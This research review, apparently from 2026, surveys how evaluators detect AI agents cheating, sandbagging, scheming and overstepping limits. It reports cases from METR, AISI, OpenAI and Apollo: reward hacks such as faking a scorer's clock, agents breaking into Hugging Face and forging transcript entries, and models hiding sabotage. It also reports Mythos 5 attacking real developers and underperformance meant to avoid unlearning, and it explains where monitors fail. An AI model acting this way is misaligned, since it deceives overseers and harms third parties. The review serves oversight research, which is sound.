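METR also compared the two methods on a set of RE-Bench runs by an earlier Claude model. Both methods caught the same two cases of reward hacking, the monitor alone caught two more, and the scores alone revealed one. If each method misses cases independently of the other, the standard estimate of the total is 3 × 4 / 2, or six cases, which leaves one that neither method found. That estimate is very rough with so few cases, and probably too low, since a subtle attempt that failed would tend to escape both methods. METR warned that its counts might be significant underestimates.

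In tests of an early version of o3, METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of HCAST runs and at least 30% of RE-Bench runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, although the tasks were also harder. In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast program but instead wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated.

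METR didn't have o3's raw reasoning, so it wrote a classifier that OpenAI ran on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random ones from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking. Ten random cases are too few to show how much the classifier missed. The reasoning closely matched what o3 had written in its outputs, so in these cases reading it mostly confirmed what METR could already see.

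### A set of runs with known answers

In October, METR (2025) released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a collection of labelled runs for testing monitors. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 tasks.

| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural runs with a labelled behaviour | 171 |
| Runs where METR instructed the model to underperform, sabotage or refuse | 1,505 |
| Harmless runs that a person checked | 1,014 |
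| Runs that METR presumed harmless | 8,229 |

Of the natural runs, 103 involved reward hacking, such as bypassing a rule or ignoring an instruction. In 32, the model gave up with plenty of its budget left. Other labels cover behaviour such as writing known answers into the code, trying every possible answer, or the model recognising that it was being evaluated. A run can have several labels.

METR estimates that 6% of the runs presumed harmless are mislabelled. That would be about 490 runs, nearly three times the total number of natural examples of bad behaviour. METR therefore tested its monitors only on runs that people had reviewed.

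GPT-5 was the best monitor, scoring 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. Each score is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. METR thought its staff could handle a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

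Suppose a monitor this good screened 10,000 runs and 0.7% of them contained reward hacking, the rate METR found for o3 on HCAST. It would catch 61 of the 70 bad runs but also flag about 500 good ones. Only about one in nine flagged runs would contain reward hacking, so the people reading them would still have to do most of the judging.

Some of the monitors' mistakes were basic. In one run, an agent was asked to make a program faster but instead altered the clock the scorer used, so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. A comment in the code described the trick. OpenAI's o4-mini, the monitor, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent hadn't tampered with any timers. METR thinks better prompts and more capable monitors would fix many such errors.

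METR also tested the monitors without the reasoning traces. They detected reward hacking about as well, probably because the cheating was already visible in the code. Sandbagging was harder to detect, since some of it appeared only in the reasoning. Baker and colleagues had found that a monitor caught far more reward hacks when it could read the reasoning. METR's result doesn't overturn that finding, because MALT has only a few reward-hacking runs with visible reasoning.

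In another experiment, a model rewrote the traces to be shorter, vaguer, partly in other languages or full of digressions. The monitors did about as well as before. But the rewriting changed only the style of the reasoning, and a trace without the incriminating thought would be a harder test.

The sandbagging results also depend on staged examples. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught, and the model often wrote that it was following instructions. METR then had another model edit such remarks, so that "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". An agent that sandbagged on its own initiative might be much less explicit. METR considers good results on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that a monitor would catch real dangers.

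### When the label decides the score

In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how cheating was treated. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. METR estimates it by running the model on many tasks of different lengths.

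METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in a similar set-up. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed details of the hidden tests.

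| Treatment of the runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in five and fails in two. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 60% (three out of five) if the evaluator leaves them out. Counting the cheats as failures puts these tasks beyond the model's 50% time horizon, while the other two methods put them within it.

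METR usually counts cheating as failure. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, this rule would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But the rule can understate a model's ability, because an agent that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting cheats as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out produces an estimate between the other two, but that estimate is very uncertain because METR was left with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

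The usual rule also makes the result depend on how well METR detects cheating. A missed cheat counts as an honest success and lengthens the time horizon, while an unusual but legitimate solution wrongly labeled as cheating shortens it. Better transcript reading could reduce both errors, but it can't show whether a model that cheated would otherwise have solved the task.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It therefore had to base its main conclusion about capability on the long-term trend and on other test scores provided by OpenAI, the model's developer. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

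METR had access to the raw reasoning and found it reassuring that so much of the misbehaviour was easy to see. It thought OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought had helped. METR might worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve the assessment before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

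### Asking the model whether it cheated

AISI found the same problem in models from different developers. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some of the cybersecurity tasks. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, and AISI suspects that the details of each model's training matter more than capability.

AISI defines cheating by the task's scope and rules, so a monitor can often identify it without deciding what the model intended. METR prompted its 2025 monitor to make a harder judgment about how likely it was that the cheating was intentional. Two careful readers could therefore reach different verdicts on the same run if one applied AISI's definition and the other judged intent.

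AISI's monitor reads both the reasoning and the actions, and labels individual steps and whole runs. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheats people had already found. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand for the capability results it publishes, and it knows of no cheat that this process has missed. AISI acknowledges that this claim is limited, since nobody can list the cheats that both the monitor and the reviewers missed.

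AISI then asked the models about what they had done. They didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and they described their conduct as wrong less than half the time. When a model did admit to an attempt, it often said the rules allowed it. Some of these answers may have been honest, if the model had misunderstood the rules, but an evaluator still couldn't use them to find the cheating.

The reasoning wasn't reliable evidence either, because models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7, which varies how much reasoning it writes at each step, rarely wrote any for the action that AISI classified as cheating. Other traces were more revealing, and in some the model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI couldn't include GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 in this comparison because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

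These results seem to conflict with a more optimistic personal view that Jordan Taylor gave in a comment on an AISI report about oversight. He thought that when AI systems deliberately do bad things, people can usually catch them, for example by monitoring their reasoning or because the systems admit to it. Both could be right if much of the cheating in AISI's tests was not deliberate in his sense, since a habitual shortcut may involve no decision to deceive that the system could admit to.

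### Shortcut or honest mistake

Slowing the scorer's clock doesn't make a program faster, and a reader can see this without the agent's reasoning. The reasoning matters more when an action could be either cheating or a mistake.

| What the action log shows | What the log can establish | What the reasoning might add |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alters the scorer's clock | The measured speed is false | How the agent came up with the idea |
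| The agent uses functions that the task forbids | It broke a rule | Whether it remembered the rule |
| The agent tries to read an answer file that doesn't exist | It looked for answers | Whether it thought the task allowed it to use them |
| The agent stops with half its budget left | It stopped early | Whether it thought it had run out of options or was holding back |

METR found examples of the second and third cases in its 2025 review and handled them differently. In one task, models often used forbidden functions and got very high scores. METR couldn't tell whether they had learned to break the rule for a better score or had just forgotten it, so it left the task out of its main results. In another task, agents wrongly assumed they had access to the answers to a set of programming problems and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have taught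 the habit, but said it wasn't clear whether the agents were really cheating.

When the trace doesn't resolve the question, evaluators can sometimes ask the model about its behaviour. After o3 produced a plan to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan was what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user intended. A "no" is good evidence that the model could recognise the problem, though it doesn't prove that the model was thinking about it when it acted.

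METR also made the rules more explicit, to see whether o3 had misunderstood one of the tasks. In the table that MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reproduces, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, and in 19 of 20 when METR told it to use only methods the designer probably intended. With so few runs, the increase could easily be chance. But the instruction clearly didn't stop the cheating, as it should have if o3 had simply been unsure what METR wanted. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

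### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how far records can reveal a motive. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The main model involved was an internal research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

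Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, was on contract to METR. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

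Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that in 30% to 40% of its tasks, the specified flaw can't give access to the flag. AISI had seen a similar reaction when it accidentally gave a model an unsolvable task. That model tried so persistently to reach AISI's evaluation systems that it set off a security alert.

The agents already had a way to work out the answers when they used exposed passwords, ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary posted the next day, says they found a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. The main attack came more than two days later. A log of only the break-in would leave out the earlier cheat, so the obvious explanation would seem to be that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

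The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym, which led them to expect that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw, so they didn't simply submit the flags. But OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, and the agents would have received full marks for submitting them. Their behaviour would have been very hard to explain without their messages and reasoning, because it depended on a false belief about the test.

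The search for Hugging Face passwords began when one agent noticed a restricted collection of runs from a similar test and thought it might be useful. Other agents hoped that records of ExploitGym runs would show how the scorer worked. The agent that handed out much of the work on the board had mostly assigned projects meant to make a cheat look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues concluded from this that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scorer.

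The agents mainly wanted information about the scorer, but they had other motives too. The agent handing out work also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might control the software its agents had to attack, which would let them substitute an easier version. Other agents joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Activity fell sharply after the attack produced nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weak evidence of what the agents wanted, because a large share of them had stopped running at the same moment for reasons the investigators couldn't determine.

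Much of this evidence comes from the messages, which were actions, so a monitor with a complete action log could have read about the supposed scorer without access to private reasoning. The reasoning was more useful for showing how individual agents understood what they were doing, including that they recognized the attack was outside their task.

### Records that the agents could alter

At least 20% of the agents clearly expressed an interest in tampering with their transcripts, because they expected a scorer to read them. In 96 transcripts, about 7%, there were false entries that showed a different command from the one the agent had run. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They looked for more serious tampering and found none, but couldn't rule it out.

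The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read it. They always said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, never people. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents didn't disguise their reasoning, but suggest that training may have taught them not to worry about it, since OpenAI tries not to score the chain of thought. The undisguised reasoning sometimes exposed a false entry in the action log. Action logs are usually stronger evidence than reasoning of what an agent did, but only if the agent cannot write to them.

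### What the investigators couldn't check

The investigation was short for an incident of this size. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected using keywords related to the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, which Wijk and colleagues estimate covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts still had small gaps.

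The METR team could ask OpenAI for more data but couldn't search its systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model or run new tests on it, because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the raw reasoning. They say OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those the report mentions. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

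The agreed scope covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of its safeguards. The investigators therefore didn't check the claim in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the protections on its public products would have detected the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. A fuller inquiry would also examine which training had encouraged this behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR thinks such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

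Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading and checked what they could by hand. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The AI readers made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI reader review the case, it suggested the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because the other agents on the message board had approved it. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch either reader lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

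## From September 2025: looking for hidden aims and awareness of being tested

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted on a false belief about how OpenAI was scoring them. A model's beliefs about a test can also make it behave better than it would in ordinary use, and then a good result is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. OpenAI and Apollo Research encountered this problem in 2025 while testing models for hidden aims.

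### Tests for covert actions

The two organisations use the word "scheming" for the covert pursuit of goals that the developer didn't intend. Since nobody can observe a goal directly, they counted covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. They never instructed a model to act covertly, but created situations in which doing so would help with some goal, which might be given in the prompt, inferred from the context or acquired in training. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 all took covert actions.

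Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describes a test in which o3 had to grade a transcript of itself underperforming on purpose, after being told that discovery would stop the model's release. Sometimes o3 graded honestly only because it had worked out that the whole situation was a test, so anyone who saw only the grades would have counted those runs as good conduct. In rare cases it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and knowingly gave the wrong grade.

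OpenAI and Apollo then trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of rules before acting. The rules forbid covert action and deception, and require a model to refuse and report the problem if it can't comply. The training covered a narrow range of situations, and different researchers built the 26 evaluations that measured its effect.

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
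|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Runs where the reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The training reduced covert actions about thirtyfold. In the remaining failures, the models sometimes ignored the rules and sometimes discussed them but broke them anyway. In a few runs they made up new principles or badly misrepresented the real ones. On a separate set of conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently, so the results aren't directly comparable, but it suggests that awareness of being tested could be one reason the effect was smaller.

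The researchers also tested whether anti-scheming training could override an aim that a model already had. They taught a copy of o4-mini to sabotage its supposed successor, "GPT-5", which made the copy much more likely to act covertly even on unrelated matters. The anti-scheming training then largely suppressed the planted goal, though when the researchers tried further to provoke the model, they still found cases where it put the goal above the rules. They knew what to look for because they had planted the goal. But if a model acquires an aim in ordinary training, a drop in covert actions could just mean that it hides the aim better.

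### Whether awareness changed the behaviour

The researchers edited o3's reasoning to find out whether awareness of being tested affected its conduct. o3 took more covert actions when they removed passages about being tested, and fewer when they added such passages. Some of its good conduct therefore depended on it having written that it was in a test. Lanham and colleagues had edited reasoning in a similar way to see whether it affected a model's answers.

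The rates in the table give a rough limit on how much of the drop in covert action could be due to the models' stated awareness of being tested. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of runs. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of them, stated awareness explains at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point drop, assuming both rates cover the same runs. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 points out of 8.4. The rest of the improvement must have another cause, which could be a real change in the models or awareness that they didn't write down.

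A model can also start mentioning more often that it is being tested without any anti-scheming training. Apollo Research compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental reinforcement learning run at OpenAI, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety or anti-scheming training. The share of test runs in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. These figures cover only what the model wrote, so the later version may have recognised more tests, written about its suspicions more often, or both. Apollo adds that models often guessed a test's purpose wrongly, and sometimes guessed correctly and misbehaved anyway.

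### Passages that were hard to interpret

These results depend on a reader noticing when a model is reasoning about a test. The odd wording testers had noticed in o3, which the researchers call a "dialect", made this harder. The models could also reason for many pages, weighing one action after another without reaching a clear conclusion.

Suppose a model's reasoning considers whether the task is a test, then what the user needs, then the chance of getting caught, and the model finally gives an honest answer. Any of those thoughts might have decided the answer, so readers could quote different passages to argue that the model was honest or to justify suspecting it. Editing the reasoning and rerunning the model is a better way to choose between these interpretations, but it takes many runs and access to the raw text. Apollo had such access only because OpenAI granted it for the length of the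 project, with limits on how fast Apollo could use it.

### Why awareness weakens a good result

Evaluators use tests to predict how a model will behave in use, which assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of the runs it takes to be tests. If it recognises half of 1,000 test runs as tests, it will misbehave in 50 of the 1,000, a rate of 5%. If it recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.5%, although it still misbehaves 10% of the time in use.

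When the model writes down its suspicion, the evaluator can set those runs aside. In the first case, that leaves 500 runs with 50 cases of misbehaviour, which gives the correct rate of 10%. In practice, the remaining runs may differ in other ways, such as by containing less temptation. If the model recognises the tests without writing that down, the evaluator can't identify the affected runs, because the reasoning and action log look as clean as a well-behaved model's. Researchers also can't repeat the editing experiment, because there is no sentence to remove.

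OpenAI applied this kind of correction to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It took 54,218 past tasks from its internal coding agents and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final step with simulated tools. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI left out tasks where either model had shown such awareness, so written awareness doesn't explain Astra's better result, although unwritten awareness still could.

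In Apollo's tests of Astra, the model mentioned being tested in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Its measured rates of misconduct were low, and in one simulated research task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model showed awareness of being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

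There is less evidence on unwritten awareness. AISI found that every Claude model in its 2026 sabotage tests could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked to. A model with that ability might use it without saying so, though the finding doesn't show that any did. The website Failure First, citing Anthropic's system card, lists a figure of about 29% for unwritten awareness in Claude Mythos Preview. An estimate like that can't come from reading the reasoning alone, and a secondhand figure is a weak basis for comparing models.

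OpenAI now tracks "metagaming", a broader category in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. A run counts as "oversight gaming" if the model appears to act on such thoughts in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. Another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, judges this by reading the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that, unlike the experiment on o3, this judgment doesn't show whether the thoughts caused the behavior. It adds that awareness can also distort results the other way, since a model may act carelessly because it wrongly believes it's in a toy environment.

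### Sabotage that another model began

AISI has looked in particular for a hidden aim to sabotage safety research. An AI agent doing this research for a company might quietly spoil the work, making later models less safe. In the scenarios described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI gives the model a research goal and a method, and varies whether the research threatens to replace the model and whether the model works alone or with a user. AISI chose some of the goals because earlier Claude models had reacted to them in unusual ways. For instance, AISI might change a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework for them, which models sometimes refused to help with.

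By April 2026 the set had grown to 297 scenarios. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four Claude models, two of them pre-release versions. AISI found no case in which a model started sabotage on its own. Its automated graders flagged a few cases, but human reviewers attributed the flags to grading errors.

AISI then made the test harder. It used a separate model to generate records of an agent sabotaging research. AISI cut these records off at various points and gave them to the tested model as its own past work. The tested model could either point out and correct the earlier sabotage or continue it.

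| Model | Continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output disagreed when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% to 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 5% to 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | No cases |

The last column covers only runs where the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. In 65% of those, Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless. If the same proportion held for all its continuations, this would have happened in between 4% and 5% of the runs. Someone reading only the output would have missed it, but a monitor with access to the reasoning could have caught it, which is one reason to keep the reasoning readable.

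It is much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview has a hidden aim. The plan to sabotage came from another model, and Mythos Preview may have followed the pattern of the text it was given. AISI doesn't know why the mismatch was so much more common in this model. It considers the continuation tests less direct evidence than the unprompted ones, but thinks they matter when one model takes over work that another began. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, though AISI says this link is unclear.

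### Limits that agents noticed and crossed

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, the case of invented identities that Eastern Eye reported, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

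OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that were out of scope. AISI hadn't specifically told them not to use the open internet in other ways. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents overstepped even in some runs where they had what they needed.

The agent's reasoning shows that it thought about these limits. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, a journalist's account, the Mythos 5 agent at first ruled out one approach because it would cause real-world harm. It then wavered over whether it was in a simulation, and eventually wrote that "the consequences are genuine" while continuing the attack. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the agent judged the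 website hosting the project to be real, yet apparently decided the developers were part of the test.

At one point the model summarising the agent's reasoning appears to have refused, and wrote that it wouldn't engage with plans to deceive people. Someone who read only the summary would have seen a warning but missed the details.

AISI later built a simulated version of the situation and ran GPT-6 Astra in it. Other models produced all the tool results, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. The outcome depended heavily on how clearly the prompt set the limits. OpenAI reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt more explicitly ruled it out. The Financial Express reports a different set of runs, in which Astra completed a simulated attack in 26 of 50 under the original instructions and in 4 of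 49 when the prompt ruled out everything it didn't list. Across AISI's main comparison, the rate was 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI also examined the reasoning in a subset of runs where Astra was especially likely to go out of bounds. Astra considered the scope of the task in every one of these runs and often went ahead anyway, so a monitor couldn't have used mentions of scope to tell the violations from the other runs. In 81% of runs, Astra tried to ask the user for permission. In 27%, it proceeded although it had received only automated messages, and in some of these it recognised in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

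### Intention, confusion or neither

When an agent's reasoning mentions a limit that the agent then crosses, we can rule out the innocent explanation that it overlooked the limit, but we still don't know why it went on. It might have understood that it was doing harm and accepted that, or it might have sincerely believed that the target was fake. It might also have been set to continue anyway, and written whatever made that seem acceptable.

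Correcting the agent's beliefs can help distinguish between these explanations, because a confused agent should stop once it learns that the target is real. AISI tried this with Mythos 5 and published the results on 23 October. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, AISI gave the model a standard summary of its work so far and either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks didn't fall. Mythos 5 often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out.

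In its reasoning, the model tended to conclude wrongly that the target was simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. Ordinary confusion should produce some errors in each direction, so this pattern suggests that the model reached the conclusion because it allowed the task to continue. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning" and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models. The term need not imply a humanlike motive. If training rewarded a model for finishing difficult tasks, it will have rewarded reasoning that let the model continue more than reasoning that led it to stop.

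The agent was trying to complete its assignment, and its reasoning almost never considered whether the attack would hurt anyone. Both facts are evidence against deliberate harm. The line about genuine consequences is harder to reconcile with that reading, but it comes from one long trace that also contains the opposite view. AISI said after its first investigation that it couldn't be certain what the agent believed at any given moment.

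Anthropic's analysis suggests that the situation alone doesn't explain the behaviour. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models given the same history did so between 0% and 13% of the time. This result comes from one point in one run, so it shows a difference between the models there but doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in general.

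Astra's case is less clear. Its attacks became rare when the prompt stated the limit plainly, which fits an agent that interprets vague instructions permissively better than one that would find an excuse to attack under any instructions. It also often suspected, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated, sometimes for good reasons such as errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly judges that its surroundings are simulated, AISI's results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to a real target. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the system card.

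A model can also wrongly believe it is in a simulation because its prompt says so. Anthropic found four other incidents in which an evaluation partner had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake had left it connected. A trace that accurately repeated what the prompt said would still be false.

Writing that it was in a test led o3 to behave better, whereas Mythos 5 behaved worse when it wrote that the target was simulated, and correcting the facts made no difference. A reader therefore can't assume that such a statement has the same effect in every model, or has any effect at all. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI warned that faulty reasoning of this kind can make harmful actions look benign to a monitor. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought and accepts the agent's statement about the target will pass the run as clean. To catch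 the error, a monitor needs facts that don't come from the agent, such as the addresses the agent contacted and a list of the systems that belong to the test.

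## From late 2025: looking for deliberate underperformance

In the Mythos 5 attacks, a monitor could compare the agent's claims about its target with the addresses the agent contacted. But when a model holds back on purpose, a reader needs to know how well it could have done, and no log records that. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* treats sandbagging as a separate problem for a related reason. In sandbagging, the model is trying to do a task badly, whereas most worries about misaligned models involve one trying to do something well. Sandbagging may not need a written plan either, since a model that knows the right answer to a multiple-choice question can pick another one without writing out any reasoning.

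### What counts as sandbagging

The usual definition of sandbagging dates from 2024 work by van der Weij and colleagues. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* defines it as "strategic underperformance on an evaluation". A model underperforms if it scores well below the best result that current prompting and training methods could get from it. The underperformance is strategic if the model or its developer expects to benefit. A company could sandbag by training its model to fail a regulator's test, much as Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that cut emissions only during testing. The definition doesn't cover underperformance in everyday work, though other researchers use the word for any intentional underperformance.

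A low score can have causes other than deliberate underperformance. A model that lacks the skill isn't underperforming. A model that refuses holds back openly, so an evaluator can count its refusals separately. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, for example, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, or 63.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as successes. A model that makes little effort, perhaps by giving up with most of its budget left, could do better but gains nothing by stopping.

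Underperformance without a purpose is the hardest of these to tell from sandbagging. The introductory post gives a hypothetical example of a model whose training data happened to include weaker models' answers to a test. The model repeats their mistakes and scores below its ability, but nobody planned this, so it isn't sandbagging. A sandbagger could give the same answers. The two cases differ in what the model or its developer believed, which may be hard to demonstrate, according to the post.

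### When the reasoning gives it away

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier research on ape language, describes two early experiments. In one, van der Weij and colleagues told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions, which shows only that a model can underperform when told to.

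In the other experiment, Apollo Research gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. The prompt also included a warning that the developers wouldn't deploy the model if it answered more than 50% of the questions correctly. The model scored lower than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

The model might only have been following the goal in its prompt, so Apollo also ran a version without one. Several models still underperformed to avoid "unlearning", a procedure that removes an ability. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) describes this version as the only clean measurement of a model's own tendencies in that set of tests, because the aim could have come only from training. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 also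 underperformed to avoid losing capabilities, in that case to serve a long-term goal.

How much a model deliberately underperforms can depend on what it is told will happen if it does well. *Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports tests that varied this stated consequence and prompted the model to reason about its goals. The consequences that lowered accuracy most, to between 18% and 24%, were restrictions on the model's autonomy or limits on its abilities. Accuracy was 96% to 97% when the stated consequence was an improvement in its abilities.

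Without the prompt to reason about goals, the effect was weaker and less consistent. Apollo found a similar result when it stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet from writing any reasoning. The model could no longer underperform consistently on three-digit multiplication, but it still underperformed slightly on one-digit addition. This fits the necessity argument, since the harder problems left the model less room to scheme while it calculated.

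*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests the role of the reasoning more directly, in older models such as GPT-4o-mini. In one run, the prompt warned that three correct answers would permanently remove the model's arithmetic ability. The model worked out that 385 + 898 is 1,283, noted which option was correct, and chose 1,265 instead. When the researchers replaced such reasoning, the model went back to the right answer. They found no case where anything outside the written reasoning caused the underperformance. On programming tasks, however, some models wrote that they intended to fail and then submitted correct code, so a monitor that flagged the stated intention would have raised a false alarm.

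In these experiments, researchers established the underperformance by comparing scores with and without the threat, then used the model's reasoning to explain the gap. They could remove the threat because they had written it. An evaluator testing a new model can't make that comparison if the model has its own reason for holding back and does so in every test it recognises.

### An auditing game

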